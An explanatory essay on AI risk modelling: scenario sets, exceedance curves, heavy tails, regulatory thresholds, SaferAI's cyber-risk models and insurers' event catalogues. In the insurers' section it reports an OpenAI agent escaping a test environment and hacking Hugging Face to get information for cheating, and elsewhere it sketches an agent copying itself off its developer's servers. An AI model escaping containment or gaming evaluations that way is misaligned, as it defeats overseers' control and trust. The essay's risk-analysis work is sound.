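# Can a Handful of Reference Scenarios Stand In for the Full Distribution of AI Harms?

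## What it would mean for a few scenarios to represent a distribution

Governments, insurers and AI developers reason about catastrophic harm from AI largely through scenarios. A scenario describes a chain of events from a cause to a harm, in enough detail that someone could estimate its likelihood and the resulting loss. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical one: a terrorist uses an AI model to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces five vials of it in a borrowed laboratory, and on a winter morning leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars, in which 5,000 people then ride. A reference scenario is one that many parties agree in advance to plan, test or compare against. A scenario set is the full list of scenarios an assessment relies on, with any weights assigned to them.

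Legislators now demand some form of risk assessment. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to model "systemic risk" with state-of-the-art methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has settled what those methods are. The range of possible harms is also so wide that every modelling effort has to pick a narrow subset of scenarios. How much can we learn from five or ten worked-out cases about all the others, especially the rare and very large ones? Answering this requires some vocabulary from engineering and insurance.

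### From a list of scenarios to a curve

The standard definition of risk is already a list of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that anyone who analyses a risk has to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each line of the answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. The risk is the complete set of N lines:

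R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". A certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion both come to $1 million under this formula, but no treasurer would treat them alike. They proposed sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up the probabilities, starting from the worst. This gives the probability of suffering at least x for every level of damage x. The graph is a staircase that descends to the right, with one step per scenario.

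The staircase is an approximation because each line of the list is a category. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage, so they draw a smooth curve through the steps and call the curve the risk. A listed scenario therefore always stands for a group of similar scenarios, even in the founding definition. The probability of a nerve agent attack on exactly those twenty subway cars on exactly that morning is practically zero, so the useful number is the probability of attacks of roughly that kind. Analysts have to judge how broad that category should be, and two who draw its boundary differently will give the same scenario different weights.

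They think a single curve is still not enough, because nobody knows the frequencies exactly. They draw a family of curves so that an analyst can be, for example, 90% confident that the true frequency of a given loss lies below a particular curve.

### The yearly loss and its tail

Insurers express the same idea in terms of a year's losses. Carpenter and colleagues apply the simplest insurance model to AI catastrophes. In this model, a random number of events N occurs in a year, each causes a random loss Z, and the year's total loss is L = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N. The yearly rate of event i is λᵢ, and the loss it causes is xᵢ. The main terms are as follows.

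| Term | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Loss distribution | The probability of each possible size of yearly loss | F(x) = P(L ≤ x) |
| Exceedance curve | For each size of loss, the yearly probability of reaching or passing it | EP(x) = P(L ≥ x) |
| Expected annual loss | Rate times loss, added up over all events | E[L] = Σ λᵢxᵢ |
| Tail | The losses at or above a high level v, which a year reaches with small probability α | L ≥ v, where P(L ≥ v) = α |
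| Tail average | The average loss in the worst share α of years | E[L given L ≥ v] |
| Heavy tail | A tail that thins more slowly than any exponential curve | E[e^(sL)] = ∞ for every s > 0 |

*Catastrophe Risk*, a handbook chapter of the International Actuarial Association (Clark, Manghnani and Chang, 2025), distinguishes two versions of the exceedance curve that actuaries draw. One is for the largest single event of the year and the other is for the year's total. If events arrive independently, the probability that the largest event costs at least x is 1 − e^(−Λ), where Λ is the sum of the rates of all events that cost at least x. The two curves nearly meet in the upper tail for rare, severe perils such as earthquakes, but the yearly total can be much higher for frequent ones such as tornadoes.

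American insurers mostly read two points off the curve, the losses with yearly probabilities of 1% and 0.4%. European insurers use 0.5%. A single point doesn't show how much worse losses get beyond it, so some insurers have moved to the tail average, also called tail value at risk. But Clark and colleagues warn that the tail average depends entirely on the part of the curve that is hardest to estimate reliably.

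Two examples illustrate the condition in the last row of the table, which *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) treats formally. If two strangers together weigh 220 kilograms, both are probably heavy, but if they together own a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. The difference is that wealth has a heavy tail and body weight does not. Mathematicians call the pattern in the wealth example the principle of the single big jump. For the main class of heavy-tailed distributions, *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) states that, far out in the tail, the sum of many independent draws has the same distribution as the largest draw alone. Under these conditions, a ruinous total almost always comes from one ruinous event.

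Omitting a few events from a scenario set makes the estimate of harm only a little too low if the distribution has a light tail, but if the tail is heavy, a single omitted event may account for most of the harm.

It is not known whether AI losses have a heavy tail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, argues from the public record that incidents per unit of use are falling while the upper bound on the loss from each is rising. It concludes that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if little is done about extreme losses, but this extrapolates from a short history. If it proves right, insurers can't rely on their usual remedy of spreading risk over more policies, because with a sufficiently heavy tail each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium.

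### The scenarios nobody has thought of

Kaplan and Garrick wrote after a dispute over whether nuclear risk studies were complete. In their paraphrase, a critic of such a study worries less about the scenarios on the list than about those the analysts missed. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category, number N + 1, for all other scenarios. This makes the list logically complete, and courses such as TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still teach this method.

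They saw the extra line as more than a trick. It turns a rhetorical question into the numerical question of what probability the line should get. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet, or it would have its own line. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, then applies as it does to any other entry.

A period without unlisted events puts an upper bound on how often they occur. If they occur at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. So T years without one rule out, at the usual 95% level, only rates above about 3/T. For a thousand reactor-years, that bound is 0.3% per reactor per year, which is useful. Four years without one, roughly the age of public chatbots, would leave open a rate of three events every four years. Even that loose bound assumes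 that future AI systems resemble past ones.

Kaplan and Garrick pass over a second gap. A triplet needs a damage figure as well as a frequency, and the fact that an event hasn't happened is no evidence of how large it would have been. Where the tail is heavy, the damage figure matters more than the frequency. Carpenter and colleagues propose a more laborious approach. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined and those that "God alone knows". They want teams to keep writing scenarios, and underwriters to keep pricing them, so that the unimagined share shrinks.

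### What counts as catastrophic

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets a threshold for where the tail begins. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, though summaries often shorten the threshold to "50 deaths". The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

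The money threshold is $1 billion, so the height of the exceedance curve at that point is the yearly probability of a qualifying loss. A loss of $1.1 billion counts the same as one of $110 billion. Because the threshold applies to a "single incident", the relevant curve is the one for the largest event in a year, not the one for the yearly total. A thousand separate AI-run frauds of $5 million each would cost $5 billion in total, but none of them would qualify.

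Legislators chose these numbers, and an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk on a scale where "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. An incident that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic under California's current threshold, but its death toll would rank as "substantial" on the experts' scale, one grade below "severe".

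The two definitions also imply different trade-offs between human harm and money. Dividing the dollar threshold by the human one gives $20 million per person killed or badly hurt in SB 53 and $100,000 per death in the survey, a ratio of 200 to 1. Neither text presents these figures as exchange rates. But combining human and financial losses into a single distribution requires an exchange rate, and the choice of rate can change how the scenarios rank.

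Loss of control fits even less well. Under SB 53, it is a kind of conduct that counts towards catastrophic risk only through the people or property it harms. The survey's scale does include intangible harms and places "authoritarian lock-in" alongside a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues note that it might belong nearer to a hundred million. Kaplan and Garrick handled mixed damage by giving each scenario several damage figures and replacing the curve with a surface. Their example, for a train carrying spent nuclear fuel, tabulates the probability that at least N people receive at least a dose D. That works because people and doses both come in units, but nobody has a unit for lost control over an AI system.

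### Four jobs for a scenario set

People use scenario sets for four purposes, and a set that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

The least demanding use of a scenario is illustration. The subway story shows that a certain danger is possible and how it might unfold. To do this, the story has to be coherent and causally plausible, but it doesn't need a probability.

A stress test checks whether a company, a bank or a power grid would withstand a given shock. Under the American Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, insurers have had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has happened, and the quoted instructions cover losses but not likelihood. The shock has to be severe enough and hit the insurer where it is weak, but it doesn't have to be likely. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish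 the worst case that is physically possible from the worst that is credible, and both from a "reference accident scenario", which is representative of a group of likely accidents. Calling a scenario a "reference" in this sense assumes that it is representative. That needs proof, because a whole industry can use the same scenario even if it isn't typical of any group of events.

Estimating the total harm or the tail requires far more. Each scenario needs a rate and a loss, and together the scenarios must account for most of the harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that scenarios need numbers to support real trade-offs, and that numbers alone don't give a comprehensive picture. Even with numbers, an incomplete set of scenarios tends to produce an estimate that is too low. Participants in a workshop reported by Jackson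 and colleagues suggested that many current AI risk models may work only as lower bounds. There is also no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

A set of scenarios can illustrate AI harms well and still give a poor estimate of their total. Suppose the set is three stories: the subway attack, AI-written malware that shuts down a hospital chain, and an AI agent that copies itself out of its developer's servers and empties bank accounts. They work well as illustrations, because a legislator who reads them will understand three different ways AI could do great harm. Now suppose each has a rate of one in a hundred per year and a loss of $2 billion (all the figures here are invented). The expected annual loss is 3 × 0.01 × $2 billion, or $60 million. But suppose there are also forty disasters that nobody wrote down, each with a rate of one in a thousand per year and a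 loss of $10 billion. They add $400 million a year. One further event, with a rate of one in ten thousand and a loss of $10 trillion, adds another $1 billion. The true expected loss is then $1.46 billion a year, and the three stories account for only about 4% of it, even if everything in them is right. Someone who relied on them alone would also think a year with $10 billion in losses was almost impossible, when the chance is about one in 25.

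The remaining job, choosing between options, can require less than making an estimate. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard higher, which Jackson and colleagues count as a good sign. Kaplan and Garrick argued that incompleteness is no reason to reject nuclear reactors, because every alternative also has unlisted scenarios. But these gaps cancel out only if they are similar in size. They may well be similar for two filters on the same chatbot. In a choice between releasing a much more capable model and waiting a year, the unlisted harms probably lie more on one side, and the decision then depends on the part of the distribution that the list leaves out.

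### The question in exact form

To call a scenario set "representative" is therefore to leave most of the claim unstated. A weighted set S has a small loss distribution of its own, F_S. It represents the full distribution F for a given decision if some measure M, such as the expected annual loss or the tail average, comes out close enough:

|M(F_S) − M(F)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest error that would leave the decision unchanged. Nobody can observe F for AI, so the evidence that the gap is small has to be indirect. Under the formula, that evidence must still be about specific harms, over a set period and in a set unit, a specific feature of their distribution, and a specific party's decision. A developer might ask whether five scenarios give the yearly probability of an incident above the SB 53 threshold to within a factor of ten, because a larger error would change whether it releases a model.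 An insurer might ask whether the same five scenarios give the average loss in the worst 1% of years closely enough to set its capital. The scenarios could easily be accurate enough for only one of them.

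## The scenario sets now used for AI harms

The European Union has made scenarios a central part of its rules for the most capable AI models, but it leaves developers to write them. Companies that sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) commit to first identifying the "systemic risks" that stem from a model. Under Measure 2.2, they then write scenarios for each risk, "appropriate" in number and level of detail. Under Measures 3.3 and 3.4, they use those scenarios to model how the risk could turn into harm, and then to estimate that risk. Before they put the model on the market, they decide whether the risk is acceptable and report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

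The Code has no test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, so a developer could write two scenarios about biological weapons or thirty. It also has no common list of reference scenarios, so two companies with nearly identical models can submit estimates based on entirely different scenarios.

The loose wording has some merit. The Code singles out four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A number of scenarios that is ample for cyberattacks, which have a long record of real cases, may be far too small for loss of control, which has almost none. A fixed minimum would also tempt companies to stop as soon as they reached it. But without one, an official who thinks a company's list is too short has no written standard to cite.

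Developers also publish safety frameworks of their own. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared what the 2025 versions had to say about cyberattacks. Most companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set capability thresholds, which describe what a model has to be able to do before stricter safeguards apply. Meta wrote out scenarios instead. It started from three outcomes it wanted to prevent and attached one scenario to each:

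- An AI breaks into a fully patched company network and holds the company to ransom or steals its most valuable secrets, with no human help and for much less than criminals charge for the service.
- An AI finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find.
- An AI runs long scams from start to finish, including the slow work of winning a victim's trust.

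None of the three scenarios has a probability. Meta uses them as tripwires, so it has to ask whether a model could make a scenario happen but doesn't have to estimate how often it would. Jackson and colleagues complain more generally that many companies' thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow threat scenarios, with weak links to evidence.

### From 560 combinations to nine models

The most explicit rule for choosing scenarios comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that a decision to release a model needs risk models that represent a large enough part of the possible harm. Their method could in principle work for all four risks named in the Code, but they have mainly tried it on cyberattacks.

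The paper first describes every attack by its attacker, target and type. Attackers are ranked on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets come from official American and British lists of critical sectors, and the attack types come from a study of real incidents. Combining the three gives 560 possibilities. The paper gives only this total, which matches five attacker levels, the sixteen sectors on the American list and seven attack types (5 × 16 × 7).

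They then prune the combinations, favouring those that have been common in the past while adding a few novel elements for variety. They drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site. From the rest, they keep the scenarios in which AI should make a difference by giving attackers new skills, letting them attack more often, or making possible something that was not possible before. Cybersecurity experts check the choices throughout.

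*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper that applies the method, also merged the sectors into four groups of targets and removed near-duplicates, leaving nine scenarios. The last column shows how the AI of late 2025 changed the estimated yearly loss, compared with a baseline where attackers get no useful help from AI.

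| Attacker | Attack | Target | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Firms with money or data | Up, the most of all nine |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion with bought passwords | Firms with money or data | Up |
| OC2 | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Firms with money or data | Up |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Firms with money or data | Up |
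| OC3 | Ransomware | Small firms with money or data | Up |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large firms with money or data | Down |
| OC4 | Sabotage of industrial controls | Small infrastructure sites | Up |
| OC4 | Sabotage of industrial controls | Large infrastructure sites | Up |
| OC5 | Espionage | Defence, government, communications | Down |

The scenarios cover nine of the 560 combinations, or less than 2%. That percentage is a poor guide to the share of losses they cover, because combinations differ enormously in how much damage they do. Ransomware against ordinary companies may well cause more damage than hundreds of the others combined. The share of losses covered could therefore be quite high, but nobody has measured it.

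The gaps are easier to see when attackers are paired with targets. Five levels of attacker and four groups of targets make twenty pairs, and the nine scenarios use five of them. Six of the nine concern firms with money or data. None concerns the fourth group, transport and emergency services. Three sectors on the American list (dams, food and agriculture, and nuclear sites) do not appear by name in any group. Each level of attacker also has only one kind of target, so the set includes spying by the most capable states but no scenario in which they sabotage a power grid.

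Past prevalence is a sensible guide to the bulk of ordinary losses, which come from frequent attacks. It works less well for the tail, where the worst event may have no precedent. The novelty rule should make up for this, but SaferAI measures the effect of AI against a baseline without AI. If an attack doesn't happen at all without AI, that baseline is zero and there is nothing to multiply. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant, and accept that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

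### What the nine models estimate

Each model comes down to one multiplication:

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product. The team breaks an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what hackers do, such as getting into a network or copying data out of it. An attack succeeds only if every step does:

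P(success) = P(s₁ given B) × P(s₂ given s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ given sₙ₋₁, B)

Here sᵢ means that step i succeeds, and B is how well the attacker's AI does on a standard test. Small improvements at every step add up quickly. With six steps that each work 80% of the time, an attack succeeds 26% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the figure becomes 53%. (These percentages are invented for illustration.)

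The team took its baseline from incident statistics, case studies and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, it used two tests, Cybench, with 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. It asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI could solve, then estimate the number of attackers or the chance of getting through a given step. This was slow because each expert had to give 50 estimates per scenario, with a range and reasons for each. The team approached 43 specialists and nine agreed, enough for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, it had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human checked the answers for implausible values.

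Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor in the formula drove the increase in all of them. There is some reason to doubt the decreases in the other two. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its average even if nothing else changes. Murray and colleagues point out both effects. The decrease in espionage losses may therefore reflect how the simulated experts give ranges more than how AI affects espionage.

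Human and simulated experts both estimated one scenario, which gives some idea of how far the simulated experts can be trusted. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the overall increase in risk was far larger, in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the same holds for the other eight scenarios, their weights are much too low, and the comparison between scenarios could also be wrong. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage and offers them for other experts to criticise.

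The numbers are also dated. "Current" AI in these models means AI that could solve 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks, the state of the art in October 2025. The team also ran a version for an AI that solves even the hardest tasks they had sampled from the two tests. Estimated risk was significantly higher still, and that version is probably the better guide to the AI systems of late 2026.

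For each scenario, the models produce a spread of possible values that shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss. It looks like a loss distribution, but it leaves out how much losses vary from year to year. Experts who knew the averages for certain would draw the same narrow spike at $1 million for Kaplan and Garrick's sure loss of $1 million and for their one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues raise the possibility of statements like "an X% chance of more than $Y in damage a year". In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may want such a figure and suggest modelling extreme losses separately. So far, the weights support an expected annual loss for each scenario but not an exceedance curve.

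Adding up the nine losses also does not give a total for AI-enabled cybercrime. The team often had to narrow a scenario to estimate it well, which left some attacks out. The scenarios also overlap. Login theft does most of its harm when someone else uses the stolen logins for ransomware, and the model of login theft includes that harm. A simple sum could therefore count some damage twice, but the omissions are probably larger, which fits the workshop view that such models give lower bounds.

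### A network instead of separate stories

Jackson and colleagues propose a different structure, a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. SaferAI also uses these networks for its calculations, one per scenario. Jackson and colleagues want a network to represent the wider system around a threat, including the defences, and to estimate whether an AI model pushes the risk past an agreed threshold. Their example is phishing, which they break down into factors such as how convincing the messages are, how well attackers pick their victims, how many messages they send and what countermeasures exist. Each path through the network amounts to a scenario, so one diagram can hold thousands of them, including many that nobody would have thought to write down. But someone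 still has to choose the variables, and the estimate leaves out any harm that depends on something outside the diagram. The number of probabilities also grows fast. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues add that standard networks can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

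### The insurers' lists

Insurers have a more immediate problem, because they may already have sold policies that would pay for AI losses without mentioning AI. CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, published a list in 2026 to help them find out. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, sort AI losses into six "event families" and illustrate each with real cases:

- Media, regulatory and protected information. The way a company built or trained its AI breaks the law, as in the claim by authors that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.
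- Output generation failure. The AI gives a person bad information. Deloitte refunded part of the fee for a report to the Australian government, worth about A$440,000, that contained invented citations.
- Automated decision failure. The AI itself acts wrongly. Air Canada had to honour a refund that its chatbot had made up.
- AI physical perils. A bad decision injures people or damages property. A Florida jury awarded $243 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver assistance.
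- Adversarial exploitation. Criminals use AI against people or machines. An employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake.
- Supply chain and dependency failure. Something goes wrong in the technology on which many companies rely. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable 5, which did not return until 1 July.

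The six families contain 28 sub-types. The paper's subtitle describes a framework for "quantifying" AI risk, but the paper doesn't assign a rate or a loss to any family. The paper's practical tool is an empty grid of the families against eleven kinds of insurance, in which an insurer marks each square as covered, excluded or unclear. An insurer can use the grid to find gaps in policy wording, but not to work out how much capital to hold.

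A family is also much broader than a scenario. Laux and colleagues place the Air Canada chatbot in the same family as the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked the platform to get information that would help it cheat. A mistaken refund and an unauthorised attack on another company both count as bad automated decisions, but an average loss for the whole family would describe neither. An insurer who wanted to attach weights would first have to split the family up.

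Insurers worry most about accumulation, where one event leads to claims on many policies at once. Laux and colleagues count failures in the AI supply chain among the most systemic of their examples, because they can affect every user of a model at the same time. *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026) reports that the insurance broker Aon also warned of accumulation in November 2026, with failures at major technology providers as its main concern. Insuring clients who use different providers may not be enough to solve the problem. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) describes research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warning that AI losses can spread even between such clients. If so, a scenario about one provider's outage would understate the losses that could occur together.

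CyberCube helps insurers measure risk, and Aon earns money by arranging cover, so both benefit if their clients see AI as a large and unfamiliar danger that calls for new products. The court cases and incidents behind CyberCube's families are public, so readers can check them. The claim that AI needs its own framework, separate from the one for cyber risk, is harder to check and also helps CyberCube's business.

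Anthropic also had a legal reason to list risks, because a company that offers shares to the American public has to disclose them to investors. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages. They range from the loss of key staff to AI systems that act harmfully "at scale without human intervention". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

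The company also told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The warning concerns the far end of the exceedance curve but gives no chain of events, amount or probability. It is weak evidence of how likely such a loss is, because investors can sue over omitted risks, which gives the lawyers who draft a prospectus good reason to include remote ones. It does show that a leading developer is unwilling to tell investors that insurance would cover the worst case. Sellers notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even a smaller loss, the $1.5 billion settlement.

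### The lists side by side

| Set | Size | How its makers chose | Harms covered | Weights | Intended job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Up to each developer | "Appropriate" number and detail for each systemic risk | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation are the named risks | Developer estimates the risk afterwards | Deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable |
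| Meta's cyber scenarios | 3 | One scenario for each outcome to prevent | Network break-ins, software flaws, scams | None | Triggering safeguards |
| SaferAI's cyber models | 9 | Past prevalence, plausibility, expected AI effect, no duplicates | Economic loss from deliberate cyberattacks | Expected annual loss for each | Comparing risks and safeguards, informing release decisions |
| Bayesian network | 1 worked case | Choice of variables | Phishing | Probabilities for the variables | Showing when a model crosses a risk threshold |
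| CyberCube's event families | 6 families, 28 sub-types | Ways in which AI affects insured risks | Legal, professional, physical and criminal losses, outages | None | Finding which policies would pay |
| Anthropic's prospectus | 93 pages | Anything that could hurt shareholders | From staff losses to existential risk | None | Disclosure to investors |

Only SaferAI has published a loss figure for each scenario in its set, which is also one of the narrowest. It could do so because it limited the set to economic damage from one kind of misuse, for which some data exist. The sets that extend furthest into the tail of the distribution contain no numbers.

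An outage at a shared AI provider is near the top of the insurers' concerns, but none of SaferAI's nine models covers it. Building more models of the same kind would not change this, because every SaferAI scenario starts with an attacker, and a provider can fail without one, through a bad update or a government order. The European Code does not include such an outage in its four named risks either.

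By contrast, the Code lists loss of control and Anthropic warns investors about it, but CyberCube has no scenario family for it. CyberCube classes the Hugging Face break-in, the nearest thing to a real case in any of these lists, as a faulty decision. That is reasonable for an insurer, who needs to know which policy pays and has little need to know why the agent did it. But a regulator who relied on the insurers' list would not learn that loss of control is a separate danger.

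Biological weapons appear in the Code and in Anthropic's prospectus. CyberCube lists them as one of six sub-types of physical peril, along with spoiled goods. None of these lists gives them a published weight. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues mention work by Righetti and Halstead that estimates how much AI might raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. Comparing that estimate with SaferAI's would require converting deaths into dollars.

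Which losses count as catastrophic depends on how harm is defined. The largest loss among CyberCube's examples, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, exceeds the money threshold in California's SB 53 but would not count as a catastrophe under that law, because it involved none of the conduct the law lists. Neither SaferAI's scenarios nor CyberCube's 28 sub-types include job losses from automation. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for such harms, which build up through many small effects over years and have no single event from which a scenario could start.

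## Simulated event catalogues in catastrophe insurance

None of these AI lists includes an exceedance curve. Property insurers have drawn such curves for hurricanes since the late 1980s, and later for earthquakes, even though the worst of these events are also too rare for past claims to be much of a guide. They use an event catalogue rather than a short list of scenarios. The catalogue is a simulated list of thousands of possible events, each with a yearly rate and a loss.

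### From a storm to a claim

A catastrophe model works through four matters in turn: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and financial terms.

To model the hazard, modellers fit statistical distributions to where past hurricanes came ashore, how fast their winds blew and how wide the ring of strongest winds was. A computer then draws thousands of new storms from those distributions. For each earthquake, it draws an epicentre, a depth and a magnitude. Modellers then use formulas to calculate each event's intensity at every location, measured as wind speed for storms and ground shaking for earthquakes.

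Exposure is the insurer's list of the buildings it covers, with the location, rebuilding cost, construction and age of each. Vulnerability comes from damage functions, which give the repair cost as a share of the rebuilding cost at each intensity. The financial terms are the deductibles, limits and reinsurance that determine how much of the damage the insurer pays for.

Identical houses on the same street can suffer very different damage, so modellers use a range of damage for each hazard intensity as well as an average. As an invented example, suppose a house would cost $400,000 to rebuild and the owner bears the first $20,000 of any damage. If a given wind does 4% damage on average, or $16,000, a calculation using only the average would show the insurer owing nothing. But if half of such houses escape damage and the other half suffer 8%, or $32,000, the insurer pays $12,000 on each damaged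 house.

Adding up the claims from one simulated storm gives one row of the event loss table, which lists each event's rate, average loss and the spread around that average. The computer then simulates, say, 10,000 versions of the coming year, with today's buildings at today's prices. For each version, it draws events at random according to their rates and records the largest loss and the total. When either set of losses is sorted from largest to smallest, the 100th shows the yearly loss with a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded, and the 50th shows the loss with a 0.5% chance.

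### Eight invented AI events

The same arithmetic works on a table small enough to check by hand. Every event, rate and loss below is invented.

| AI event family | Yearly rate | Loss ($bn) | Rate × loss ($bn) | Yearly chance of an event at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of automated fraud | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 58.7% |
| Faulty advice to millions of customers | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 32.0% |
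| Long outage at a large AI provider | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 16.9% |
| Malware that shuts down ports and hospitals | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 8.1% |
| Trading agents that wreck a financial market | 0.02 | 50 | 1.0 | 3.4% |
| Attack on several power grids | 0.01 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.5% |
| Regional epidemic from an engineered germ | 0.004 | 500 | 2.0 | 0.5% |
| Global pandemic from an engineered germ | 0.001 | 5,000 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
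| **Total** | 0.885 | | **10.3** | |

The fourth column adds up to an expected annual loss of $10.3 billion. The last column gives the chance that the year's largest event reaches a given loss, 1 − e^(−Λ), where Λ is the combined yearly rate of events at least that large. For events of $50 billion or more, Λ is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.035, which gives a yearly chance of about 3.4%. For $500 billion or more, Λ is 0.005 and the chance is about 0.5%, or one year in 200.

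Few years would look like the average. About 41% would have no event, and in 92% the largest event would cost less than $10 billion. The four smallest families produce 96% of the events but only 13% of the expected loss. Nearly half of the expected loss comes from a pandemic that occurs on average once in a thousand years.

With only eight rows, a small change in one rate can also move the estimated loss a long way. The exact chance of an event of $500 billion or more in a year is 0.499%, just short of the 0.5% that European insurers use, so on a strict reading their figure is the next loss down, $100 billion. If the epidemic's rate were 0.0041 instead of 0.004, the figure would be $500 billion. With thousands of events, the losses are closer together and such a change matters less. The tail average is steadier, because the largest loss in years with an event of $500 billion or more averages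 about $1.4 trillion whether the chance of such a year is just below 0.5% or just above it.

Simulating more years reduces random error. In 10,000 simulated years the pandemic should occur ten times on average, but about a quarter of such runs would contain fewer than seven pandemics or more than thirteen. Running a million years removes most of this error, but it can't show whether the assumed annual rate of 0.001 is right. At a rate of 0.01 the expected annual loss would be $55.3 billion, and at 0.0001 it would be $5.8 billion.

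### Why insurers trust a hurricane catalogue

Insurers have better grounds for their hurricane rates. Physics rules out many events. A hurricane draws its energy from warm water and weakens over land, so modellers can ignore the possibility of a Category 5 storm in Nebraska. They set the rates using government agencies' long records of past storms. For earthquakes, geologists extend the record by looking for traces of much older quakes. Insurers in Florida and the Gulf states have also given modellers claims data from past disasters, so the modellers can compare predicted damage with real damage.

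Even so, Clark and colleagues advise readers to think of the exceedance curve as a "fuzzy area". A hurricane model has thousands of damage functions for different kinds of building, most of them based on expert judgement. Useful data on losses as rare as one year in 250 are hard to get for any peril. Models don't usually come with confidence bands either. Agreement between competing models isn't very reassuring, because the firms work largely from the same public data. *Reimagining history* (2017), written by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, with the modelling firm RMS, warns that a shared record can bias all the models in the same direction.

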